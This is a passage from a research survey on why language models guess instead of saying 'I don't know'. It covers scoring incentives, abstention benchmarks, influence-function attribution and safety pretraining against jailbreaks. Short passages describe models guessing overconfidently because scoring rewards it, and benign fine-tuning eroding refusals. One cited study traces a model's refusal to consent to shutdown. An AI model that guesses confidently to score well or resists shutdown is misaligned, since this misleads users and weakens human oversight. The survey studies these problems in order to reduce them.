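with a probability of at least 99%. *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by *N*, and *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. With 100 million examples, 20 million of them one-off birthdays, *s* is 20%. The next two terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at least 18% of the time.

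Country capitals appear often in the corpus, and models rarely get them wrong. Models often invent references to books and articles, which is harder to explain because most works are mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

The *Nature* version also addresses the scarcity hypothesis, rejecting the conjecture that removing errors from the corpus and adding abstentions would resolve most hallucinations, since the bound holds even for a corpus with plenty of abstentions. But under the formula, adding abstentions could still lower the minimum error rate. Abstentions count towards *N* but not towards the one-off facts, so if half of the 20 million birthdays were replaced with "I don't know", *s* would fall to 10% and the minimum error rate to about 8%.

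The larger difficulty is that the abstentions in a corpus reflect what its writers didn't know. An obituary writer knows when the person was born and states the date. A model that has seen the date once, or never, needs to abstain there, and no amount of human text shows it doing so. More human abstentions would teach the model how often people abstain and on which subjects, which may have little to do with what the model hasn't learned.

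Base models seem to have some information about the gaps in their knowledge. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the pretrained GPT-4 gave to its answers closely matched how often those answers were right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, which is one reason to look to later training for the cause of guessing.

### The expected score of a guess

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. A model that is 30% confident averages 0.3 points by guessing and 0 by abstaining. If a wrong answer loses one point, the same guess averages 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 points, and the model should abstain. In general, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) makes guessing worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above *t*.

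| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 30% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence | Guess if confidence is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave a little, though its grading scale might still rank "I don't know" below an answer with made-up details. Such grading can rank a model above one that makes far fewer errors. For example, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, even though more than three-quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong.

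They propose writing the scoring rule into each question, which they call an *open rubric*. They tested this with a simple method of reducing errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. On SimpleQA with ordinary scoring, the method lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. It also lowered accuracy for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When the question stated the rule, the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero, where the models chose the better of their two answers instead of abstaining.

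Even without the extra check, stating the penalty changed the models' behavior. With a one-point penalty, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points and Grok 4 averaged 0.02 when the question didn't mention the penalty, compared with 0.18 and 0.22 when it did. The models could therefore abstain more when told that errors would be penalized, which suggests a weak disposition more than a missing capability. But they were still overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

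None of this shows that scoring made existing models guess. Kalai and colleagues didn't train models under different scoring rules, and benchmark scores mostly influence training indirectly, through the data and methods that developers keep. Outcome-reward reinforcement learning can encourage guessing more directly. It typically gives "I don't know" the same reward as a wrong answer, so training can discourage it through the same side effect that Feng and colleagues found for admissions of failure. Measuring how often models abstain before and after each training stage would show whether this happens in practice.

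### Abstention across the stages of training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) made such a comparison possible by assembling 20 datasets that mix more than 35,000 unanswerable questions with answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. Others leave out information needed to answer, as when a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. For math and science, the researchers took ordinary benchmark problems and deleted everything before the final question.

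A response counted as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out what made the question unanswerable. A small Llama model judged the responses, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time. The main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion, and models that were more accurate on answerable questions weren't reliably better at abstaining. The 20 models date from 2025 or earlier, so we can't infer much about the newest ones from these scores, but the comparisons between stages of training still provide evidence about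 the cause.

Those comparisons used Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy from each stage of post-training. SFT and preference optimization of the Llama 3.1 base model raised recall in most scenarios, and reinforcement learning for verifiably correct answers then lowered it. That last step is the best evidence here for the reward explanation, because the models before and after it had the same pretraining corpus and earlier fine-tuning data.

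For questions with missing context, recall instead fell sharply during SFT and ended below the base model's level. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the SFT data contained few prompts of this kind. If so, the model learned from thousands of examples to answer questions rather than abstain, and scarcity in the fine-tuning data caused the decline. Scarcity in pretraining text can't explain a decline from the base model. It could help explain why recall started low in the other scenarios, although a base model may fail to abstain simply because it hasn't yet learned to respond to questions. A base model's rambling may also be mistaken for abstention, which would exaggerate the later decline.

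### Reasoning models that answer anyway

Two models with extra training in reasoning were worse at abstaining than the chat models they came from. Abstention fell by 24% on average in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B, compared with Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-32B. It fell even on math and science questions, where reasoning training is supposed to help. The models often made up the missing information and then solved the resulting problem.

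Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that a reward favoring definite answers caused the 24% drop in abstention. But both reasoning models learned without a reward, by SFT on solutions written by other reasoning models. Those solutions nearly always end in an answer, perhaps because a reward shaped the models that wrote them, and the two models learned to copy them. We therefore can't use the drop to separate the effect of a reward from that of a shortage of abstentions in the fine-tuning data. The Tülu comparison isolates the reward better.

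Letting s1.1 reason for longer, from 512 up to 4,096 tokens, made it more accurate on answerable questions but left abstention on unanswerable ones unchanged or made it worse. The reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised abstention recall in both ordinary and reasoning models, without causing many needless abstentions. As with hedges, the models could abstain when instructed but didn't do so by default.

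### Restoring abstention with fine-tuning

If the information is still there, a little training might be enough to restore abstention. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) damaged the behavior in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by fine-tuning it on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions with answers. They then trained the model on examples of declining questions it couldn't answer. After about 60 gradient steps (updates to the model's weights), it had regained much of its lost honesty.

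Probes gave similar results. They could predict from the damaged model's activations whether a question was answerable, and probes trained on its activations from before the damage worked almost as well. Shi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning left the model's knowledge of its own limits intact and impaired only its ability to express that knowledge.

The conclusion may be too broad. The questions in these tests had false premises, which often make a question sound odd. A probe that detects odd questions wouldn't necessarily detect an ordinary question about a birthday the model never learned. The starting model had also been through Meta's post-training, which presumably trained it to abstain. Sixty steps were enough to revive this recent habit, but a base model that never had it might need far more.

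The wider results show how easily such training can make a model abstain too often. Shi and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of abstentions that were appropriate), and a refusal gap, which is the abstention rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones. The table compares the damaged model with the same model after training on examples of abstention.

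| Test | F1, before → after | Refusal gap in points, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| False premises | 56.5 → 68.6 | 23.3 → 20.9 |
| Nonexistent concepts | 35.5 → 68.3 | 13.8 → 8.9 |
| Altered search questions | 32.4 → 71.2 | 17.1 → 32.5 |
| Known and unknown questions | 68.5 → 80.4 | 50.1 → 53.8 |
| SelfAware | 67.0 → 64.5 | 51.1 → 50.8 |

The F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because a model can score well by always abstaining. If half the questions are unanswerable, such a model has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, which gives an F1 of 67. On the nonexistent-concepts test, assuming an even split, the two measures imply that the damaged model abstained on 24% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones. After training, those rates were 98% and 89%, so the training had mostly taught the model to abstain whether or not a question was answerable. The model's accuracy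 on HotpotQA also fell, from 30.7% to 27.1%.

The repair carried over unevenly to other questions. On SelfAware, the F1 score fell slightly. In a second model, damaged by fine-tuning on medical exam questions, it fell from 62.7 to 54.7, and the refusal gap narrowed from 45.9 to 28.7 points. Using a few examples in the prompt instead of training lowered the HotpotQA model's F1 score on all five tests, including a drop from 56.5 to 16.2 on false premises.

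Shi and colleagues' method works better. It finds the neurons that matter most for abstention and least for the new task, restores their values from before fine-tuning, and adjusts them to fit the rest of the network. The refusal gap widened on four of the five tests, to 35.8 points on nonexistent concepts, and HotpotQA accuracy stayed at 30.3%. This is good evidence that fine-tuning had masked the earlier behavior instead of erasing it. But the method needs an earlier version of the model that abstains well. Developers without one have to find better training examples, perhaps by using influence functions to choose which to rewrite.

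### Guessing rates in current models

The newest models differ widely in how often they guess. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge across many topics, measures this with a hallucination rate. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly instead of abstaining. The first four figures below are from October 2026, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The last two are from November, in the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

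| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows more. Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly, got about 2% wrong and abstained on the other 50%. The test's overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Argon scored 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48, which implies that Opus was right on about 65% of questions, wrong on 17% and abstained on 17%. The scores are close, but Opus gave about eight times as many wrong answers.

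A model can abstain more without becoming less accurate. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found on an earlier version of the test that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy had risen by four points. The rate also depends on which questions are asked. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports a rate of 15% for Argon on that earlier version. After Artificial Analysis replaced some of the questions, Argon's rate dropped to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed.

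The spread suggests that post-training has a large influence on abstention. The three companies probably train on much of the same public web, so the frequency of "I don't know" probably doesn't differ enough between their corpora to produce rates of 4% and 59%. The fall between successive OpenAI models also suggests this, since ordinary web text can't have changed that much in the meantime. Argon's result also shows that a model can learn to abstain on most of the facts it lacks, even if people rarely do so in writing.

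Scoring rules may be changing too. In the October version of its main index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination. With these weights, a model that gets half the questions right and abstains on the rest would break even on one more guess at about 50% confidence, so the guess at 30% would lower its score. Kalai and colleagues asked for this kind of incentive, although the models in the table were probably in development before the firm introduced it.

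Still, none of the three companies has disclosed its pretraining corpus or its post-training data. Google could have added synthetic examples of abstention during midtraining, in which case some of Argon's advantage would come from the base model. The companies may also filter the web differently, and their models differ in size and in how much they reason before answering. To separate these causes, researchers would need the base model and a copy of the model from each later training stage, as Tülu's developers released. They would also need to count how often each stage's data contains an abstention where one is appropriate.

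## Tracing abstention to individual training examples

Comparing training stages can show when a model starts or stops abstaining, but not which examples are responsible, because every stage contains thousands or more. Researchers use *data attribution* to look for those examples. If it worked well, they could trace a model's "I don't know" to the text that produced it and see whether such text was scarce. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this for abstention, using SFT data, in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. Deleting the examples with the most extreme attribution scores had little consistent effect, but rewriting their responses changed how often the models abstained.

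### How influence functions work

The direct way to measure an example's effect is to train the model again without it. Doing this for each of 64,000 examples would take 64,000 training runs. An influence function instead uses the finished model to estimate what would change if one example had counted slightly more during training.

Let *θ* be the model's weights and *L*(*z*, *θ*) the loss on a training example *z*, which is high when the model gives the example's response a low probability. Training on *N* examples looks for the weights that minimize the average loss, *J*(*θ*). If one example gets a small extra weight *ε*, the best weights are now those that minimize

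*J*(*θ*) + *ε* · *L*(*z*, *θ*)

At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so these weights satisfy

∇*J*(*θ*) + *ε* · ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*) = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list of how fast a quantity changes with each weight. Differentiating the equation with respect to *ε*, at *ε* = 0, gives

*H* · d*θ*/d*ε* + ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*) = 0, and therefore d*θ*/d*ε* = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of *J*. It describes the curvature of the average loss, or how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from the minimum. A single example can shift the weights only a little in directions where the loss rises sharply.

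The last step goes from weights to behavior. Let *f*(*θ*) measure the behavior, for example as the average log-probability that the model gives to a set of abstentions. By the chain rule, the influence of *z* on *f* is

*I*(*z*) = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

A positive score predicts that giving *z* more weight would make the abstentions more likely. Deleting *z* corresponds to *ε* = −1/*N*, so the predicted change in *f* is −*I*(*z*)/*N*.

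For example, suppose that a model has a single weight *θ*, the training data is the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and the loss on each number is ½(*z* − *θ*)². The best *θ* is their average, 5. Here *H* is 1 and the gradient for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, so the influence of the 9 on *θ* is 4. Deleting it should therefore lower *θ* by 4/3, to 3.67. The best *θ* without the 9 is actually 3, the average of 2 and 4. The estimated change is in the right direction but too small, because the estimate is accurate only for slight changes to the data, and this one deletes a third of it.

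### Approximating the curvature

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, too many to store or invert. Luo and colleagues therefore used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) had scaled EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*.

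EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers. For a single layer with 2,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, the full curvature matrix would have 256 trillion entries, so EK-FAC replaces it with two smaller matrices that have 68 million entries in total. One describes how the inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at the outputs vary together. Inverting the two matrices separately is enough to invert their combination. EK-FAC then corrects the estimated curvature in each direction.

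The derivation also assumes that training has reached a single best set of weights. Developers usually stop before that point, and many sets of weights may fit the data equally well, in which case *H* may have no inverse. Grosse and colleagues use a related matrix without negative curvature and add a small constant along its diagonal so that it always has an inverse. The result estimates only how the weights would shift if the model learned from *z* while staying close to its present weights and predictions. Grosse and colleagues expect such estimates to miss larger reorganizations during training.

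### Changing 1,600 examples

Luo and colleagues wrote a short abstention for each of 300 questions that a model should decline to answer, such as when AI will take over the world. They used the average log-probability of these abstentions, *f*, to score 64,000 SFT examples for each of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they took the 1,600 examples (2.5%) with the highest scores, which should encourage abstention, and the 1,600 with the lowest, which should discourage it.

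One high-scoring example asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response declines because Alice is fictional. A low-scoring example asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the response compares them anyway.

The researchers then retrained each model from its base version with one change to a selected set of training examples. They deleted the examples, doubled their weight, or replaced only their responses. Each replacement was either one of 80 stock abstentions or one of 20 statements such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request." For comparison, they made the same changes to random sets. They kept the order of the training data fixed.

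If the scores were accurate, deleting the high-scoring examples should have reduced abstention and doubling their weight should have increased it. The low-scoring examples should have had the opposite effects. Instead, the effects of both changes were unstable during training, were no more reliable than those for random examples, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Using other weights, or selecting 800 or 3,200 examples, didn't produce a consistent pattern either.

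Rewriting the same examples had much clearer effects. Rewriting them with stock abstentions made the models abstain more, while using statements of compliance made them abstain less. Both effects were generally larger than those from rewriting random examples, and they tended to grow with the number of rewritten examples. The table gives abstention recall on AbstentionBench questions after training on stock abstentions.

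| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | High-scoring examples rewritten | Low-scoring examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The random and selected sets received the same number of stock abstentions, so the effect depended on which prompts the abstentions followed. A probe of the model's activations showed that the selected prompts resembled unanswerable questions more than typical prompts did. Rewriting the responses to the selected prompts therefore probably raised the frequency of abstention after prompts like these more than rewriting responses to random prompts did.

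Choosing the prompts that most resembled unanswerable questions worked less well for strengthening abstention. Luo and colleagues suggest that many of those prompts were already paired with abstentions, which left little to improve. The most useful prompts may call for an abstention but not yet have one, like the question about music. This is some evidence that a shortage of abstentions in fine-tuning data weakens the behavior, but it isn't evidence about pretraining text.

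The models also abstained more often when they should have answered. When the researchers rewrote the low-scoring examples for OLMo2-7B, the share of its abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77% to 68%. Together with the recall and accuracy figures, this implies that the model abstained on about 25% of answerable questions, up from about 11%. The gap between its abstention rates on unanswerable and answerable questions widened only slightly, from about 36 to 39 percentage points. Much of the gain in recall therefore came from abstaining more often in general. One likely reason is that the stock abstentions replaced every response in the selected set, including any good answers.

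The gains were still concentrated on the kinds of question used to compute the scores, mainly those with false premises or no known answer. On questions that left out necessary context, rewriting the selected examples didn't consistently work better than rewriting random ones.

The scores partly carried over between models. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B shared 41.5% of their high-scoring examples and 49.5% of their low-scoring ones. In the three larger models, rewriting examples chosen with the smallest model's scores generally worked better than rewriting randomly chosen examples. Developers might therefore be able to use a small model to choose which examples to rewrite for a large one.

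### The same test on refusal

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B with refusal, which here means declining a request because fulfilling it would be harmful. The table shows safety scores (higher is safer) on two sets of harmful requests. "Selected" means the examples with the highest influence scores for refusal.

| Change to 1,600 examples | HarmBench, selected / random | WildJailbreak, selected / random |
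|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 79.2 |
| Rewritten as refusals | 85.9 / 84.4 | 88.0 / 79.5 |
| Rewritten as compliance | 41.6 / 63.1 | 33.4 / 34.6 |
| Weight doubled | 81.6 / 85.3 | 77.9 / 79.3 |
| Deleted | 82.5 / 80.6 | 78.4 / 76.3 |

As before, rewriting examples had larger effects than deleting them or doubling their weight. Doubling the weight of the examples that should have discouraged refusal even raised the HarmBench score slightly, to 86.3.

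The choice of examples mattered less consistently than it had for abstention. On WildJailbreak, rewriting random responses as compliance reduced safety almost as much as rewriting the selected ones. This may be because the replacements, 1,600 eager promises to comply, could teach a model to agree to almost anything, regardless of the prompts they follow. Rewriting the selected examples as refusals also hurt performance on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. The score fell from 51.6 to 25.2.

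### Influence scores and causes

An influence score predicts the effect of slightly changing an example's weight. Deleting examples and doubling their weight are the closest practical tests of that prediction, and the scores did poorly on both. Rewriting the responses succeeded, but it changes what the examples teach. Its success shows that the selected prompts are useful for teaching abstention, but it doesn't show that their original responses caused the model to abstain or to answer.

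Deletion may have had so little effect because the examples were redundant. If 5,000 examples teach the same habit, deleting 1,600 leaves 3,400, which may be enough to teach it. The scores may also measure the wrong thing. Luo and colleagues computed them from the probabilities of 300 fixed abstentions, but tested whether the models abstained when generating their own answers.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, had already warned that a change in weights need not produce a matching change in behavior. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones, which made it comply with harmful requests. Three gradient-based methods ranked a harmful example first in at most 7.3% of cases, while comparing the model's internal activations did so in 97.7%. This test assumes that the harmful examples were the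 most influential, which is plausible because fine-tuning on harmless examples alone left the model safe.

Filtering has also had disappointing results with other attribution methods. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee removed SFT examples linked to habits such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. This had very little effect on most of the habits they studied in OLMo models. The result for bold text is disputed, as a reader who tried to replicate their work reported that removing the bold formatting from the right examples did help. That change is closer to rewriting the examples than deleting them, since they stay in the data.

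Whether an example counts as influential can also depend on the attribution method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. The methods were based on gradients, internal activations, text embeddings or shared words. They found little agreement across these categories about which examples mattered.

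### What attribution has found in pretraining text

Attribution is even harder for pretraining, because scoring every document for even one question takes about as much compute as pretraining itself. Researchers have therefore searched only part of the corpus.

Grosse and colleagues looked for the training documents that most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top documents mostly shared words with the reply. One was a news article about a government that had "no right to continue existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top documents shared the reply's theme, such as a science fiction scene in which a crew prepares to leave the ship's computer behind, and a story about a man who expects to die in a desert. Grosse and colleagues concluded that models produce such replies by imitating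 similar behavior in their training text, not by sophisticated planning.

They also found that a document had a noticeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply. If the same holds for self-correction, a corpus would need to show the error before the correction.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared how two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, answer factual and mathematical questions. The researchers ranked 5 million pretraining documents by influence on each answer. For the smaller model, the answer appeared somewhere in the top 500 documents for 55% of factual questions but only 7.4% of mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%.

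The documents that influenced answers to math questions often showed how to solve a problem of the same kind. One contained a short JavaScript function that calculates the slope of a line. A document also tended to have a similar influence on answers to questions that used the same method with different numbers. Ruis and colleagues infer that pretraining data may not need to cover every case if it demonstrates the right procedures.

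However, the influence carried over only between questions on the same mathematical task, so the result is weak evidence that a habit such as checking one's work would spread across subjects.

Sampling is a particular problem for rare behaviors, because even 5 million randomly chosen documents may include no example of one. Attribution could still list the most influential documents in the sample, but that list could omit every document that taught the behavior.

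Neither study tested its findings by pretraining a model again without the influential documents. Ruis and colleagues did run this kind of test on fine-tuning data, and removing influential documents lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. Deleting influential documents can thus have the predicted effect in some settings, though it did not for abstention.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested attribution in pretraining more directly, using small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They collected every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun ("The boy hurt himself"), and trained one model with those sentences and another without them. They then took test questions that only the first model got right and checked whether influence functions picked out the sentences withheld from the second.

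How well tracing worked depended on what the model had learned. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences had the right property. For reflexive pronouns, the best figure was 30%, although a simple keyword search found the right sentences every time. Facts were also hard to trace, with a best figure of 35%. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, the highest-ranked sentences often mentioned only Paris or only France.

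Some of the sentences without the property were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "himself" after "the boy". Sindlinger and colleagues conclude that influence functions find relevant text on average, but that this text often lacks the property of interest. An attribution study of "I don't know" might similarly rank documents about unsolved mysteries above documents in which someone admits ignorance.

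Recent work on the origins of refusal has mostly concerned fine-tuning. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) studied how 200 SFT examples affected refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They built a simple formula that predicts refusal from 75 features of the model's activations, such as whether a prompt stereotypes a protected group, then measured how one training step on each example would change the formula. Leaving out examples that mainly affected unintended features raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points compared with training on all of them. However, on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, the formula predicted refusal only slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome (69.6% versus 68.0% accuracy). Meta had also already post-trained the model, so the experiment can't show what pretraining contributed.

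In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) propose using attribution to choose pretraining text. Researchers would look for a property that the influential documents share, then test whether new text with that property helps. They advise against simply adding more of the highest-scoring documents, because the model may have nothing left to learn from text that helped it before.

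Matlin and colleagues' main example is an experiment by Coalson and colleagues (2025) on toxic language in a small model. Deleting the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Penalizing about 2% of individual tokens during pretraining reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. Whole documents were too coarse a unit because a mostly harmless page can contain a few toxic words. Admissions of error could pose the same difficulty, because they often take up one sentence of a long document. Matlin and colleagues add that attribution is worth using only if, with the same total computing budget, it leads to better data than selection methods that require less computation.

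No published study appears to trace a model's admissions of error, hedges or "I don't know" answers to individual pretraining documents. Attribution therefore can't yet confirm or rule out the idea that these behaviors are weak because they are rare in pretraining text.

The method that Sindlinger and colleagues used for grammar could be adapted to test whether models learn to retract claims from passages in which writers retract theirs. Researchers would train small models with and without those passages and compare how often the models retract their own claims. Finding the passages would be the hardest part. A program can search for a word like "himself", but people admit mistakes in many different ways, and a few hundred missed passages might be enough to teach the behavior.

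## Refusals written into pretraining data

Researchers can add documents that show a behavior and measure what changes, instead of tracing the behavior back to particular documents. In *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) surveyed research on abstention, which they define to include refusals of harmful requests, and found no work that dealt with pretraining. Researchers have since added refusals to pretraining text.

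Polite refusals are probably rare on the web. People who don't want to help with a harmful request on a forum can ignore it, and pages that give dangerous instructions don't include refusals. Developers usually teach refusal in post-training, which takes little data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which models often responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts when about 5% of their fine-tuning examples were refusals. However, refusals may last longer if the pretraining text contains them too.

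### Turning harmful pages into refusals

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on web text they had sorted by safety and partly rewritten. They scored pages from 0 (suitable for everyone, including children) to 5 (content such as violent threats). Two classifiers scored each page and the higher score counted, so that few unsafe pages slipped through. Automatic scoring can go badly wrong. One model they tested for the job gave a 4 to an article about motorized sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure.

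Llama-3.1-8B rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3 as textbook chapters, podcast scripts and conversations that explain why a subject is sensitive. For example, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

The researchers turned the pages that scored 4 or 5 into RefuseWeb, a collection of dialogues. In each one, a user asks for something based on the page's harmful content, and an assistant declines, explains why and, where possible, suggests an alternative. To vary the data, the researchers replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as student and teacher. They also turned the dialogues into articles about the ethical principle involved, and they call these articles Moral Education data.

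RefuseWeb makes refusals more frequent in text about harmful subjects. The original pages follow a harmful subject with more harmful text, whereas in the dialogues someone declines a harmful request.

The researchers also scattered a warning token through text that the classifiers had marked as unsafe. When the model generates text, a search method called SafeBeam discards the half of candidate continuations most likely to lead to this token.

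### Attack success after ordinary fine-tuning

The main measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful prompts for which a model produces the harmful content. Before any post-training, the rate was 44% for a model pretrained on ordinary data and 11% for the safety-pretrained one. SFT that included refusals then lowered the rate to nearly zero for all the models, so a test at this point would have shown no benefit from the changes to pretraining.

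The benefit reappeared after benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless data, in this case grade-school math problems. Such training can weaken refusals even though it is unrelated to safety, perhaps because the model drifts back towards the behavior it learned in pretraining.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
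| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus Moral Education | 20.0% |
| With warning tokens as well | About 8% |

The models in the first five rows had the same post-training, with no reinforcement learning, so neither rival explanation accounts for the differences between them.

Training only on the safest pages made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Filtering removes the situations that call for a response along with the bad responses.

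Adding rewritten pages lowered the rate by 10.2 percentage points, adding refusals lowered it by 8.5, and adding Moral Education lowered it by 5.1. The paper describes Moral Education's gain as the largest, but it is the smallest of the three in the paper's own figures. The researchers added the components in only one order. Since the ethics articles teach much the same lessons as the dialogues, they might have produced a larger drop if they had been added first.

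The 8.5 points may not all come from the act of refusing. The refusals also brought back the most harmful subjects, which the earlier mixes had left out. Training on the same pages rewritten without a refusal would show how much the subjects matter by themselves.

The experiment also doesn't show that refusals have to come early. The models pretrained on RefuseWeb had seen more refusals in total than the others, and the same dialogues might have worked as well in post-training. Maini and colleagues did compare early and late training for the warning tokens. After benign fine-tuning, the attack success rate was about 30% when the tokens had been introduced only in fine-tuning and about 8% when they had been in the pretraining data. However, the model with the 8% rate apparently had also been trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and ethics articles. Compared with similar models without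 the tokens, adding them in fine-tuning lowered the rate by about 9 points (from 38.8%) and adding them in pretraining lowered it by about 12 (from 20.0%), a much smaller difference than the one between 30% and 8%.

A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), varied when safety data was first added and found that the best time depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary generation, models withstood benign fine-tuning best when they began receiving the data after 20% or 60% of pretraining. With SafeBeam, including it from the start worked best.

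### Safety judgments between passages

Li, Tang and colleagues (June 2026) argued in *Beyond Safe Data* that making pretraining text safe isn't enough, because a model can infer unsafe answers from it. They tested this with invented drugs and effects. A model was allowed to describe a drug's effects, including harmful ones, but not to name a drug that would cause a given harm.

The researchers removed every statement that started from a harm and named a drug that causes it. After post-training and then benign fine-tuning, the model still answered 43.2% of the forbidden questions, because it could work backward from what it had learned about drugs' side effects. When they instead rewrote those statements as warnings, the rate was 62.0%. Removing all mention of harmful effects brought the rate close to zero but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

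The models were small, at 135 million parameters, but the result shows that a behavior can appear in a model even if it never appears in the corpus. As with the color of bananas, common facts can make up for a missing statement. The experiment doesn't test RefuseWeb's approach, because the rewritten statements were warnings, not refusals.

Li and colleagues propose an alternative called Safety Reflection Pretraining. They divide each document into passages of up to about 100 words and use a small classifier to label each one as "safe", or as "unsafe" with a category of harm. They insert the label directly after the passage, and if the passage is unsafe, they end the document there. The model learns to judge what it has just written and to stop if it is harmful. This resembles the retry data in the math experiments, where a reaction immediately followed every error.

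Li and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Before post-training, attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time against the ordinary model and 2.92% against the one with reflections. The rate was 1.01% for a variant with short hints connecting successive passages. The 9.89% isn't directly comparable with the 44% for Maini and colleagues' ordinary model, because the two models were trained on different text.

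They also tested whether the reflections had to be in both pretraining and post-training. The table shows the results on one set of attacks.

| Where the model saw reflections | Attack success |
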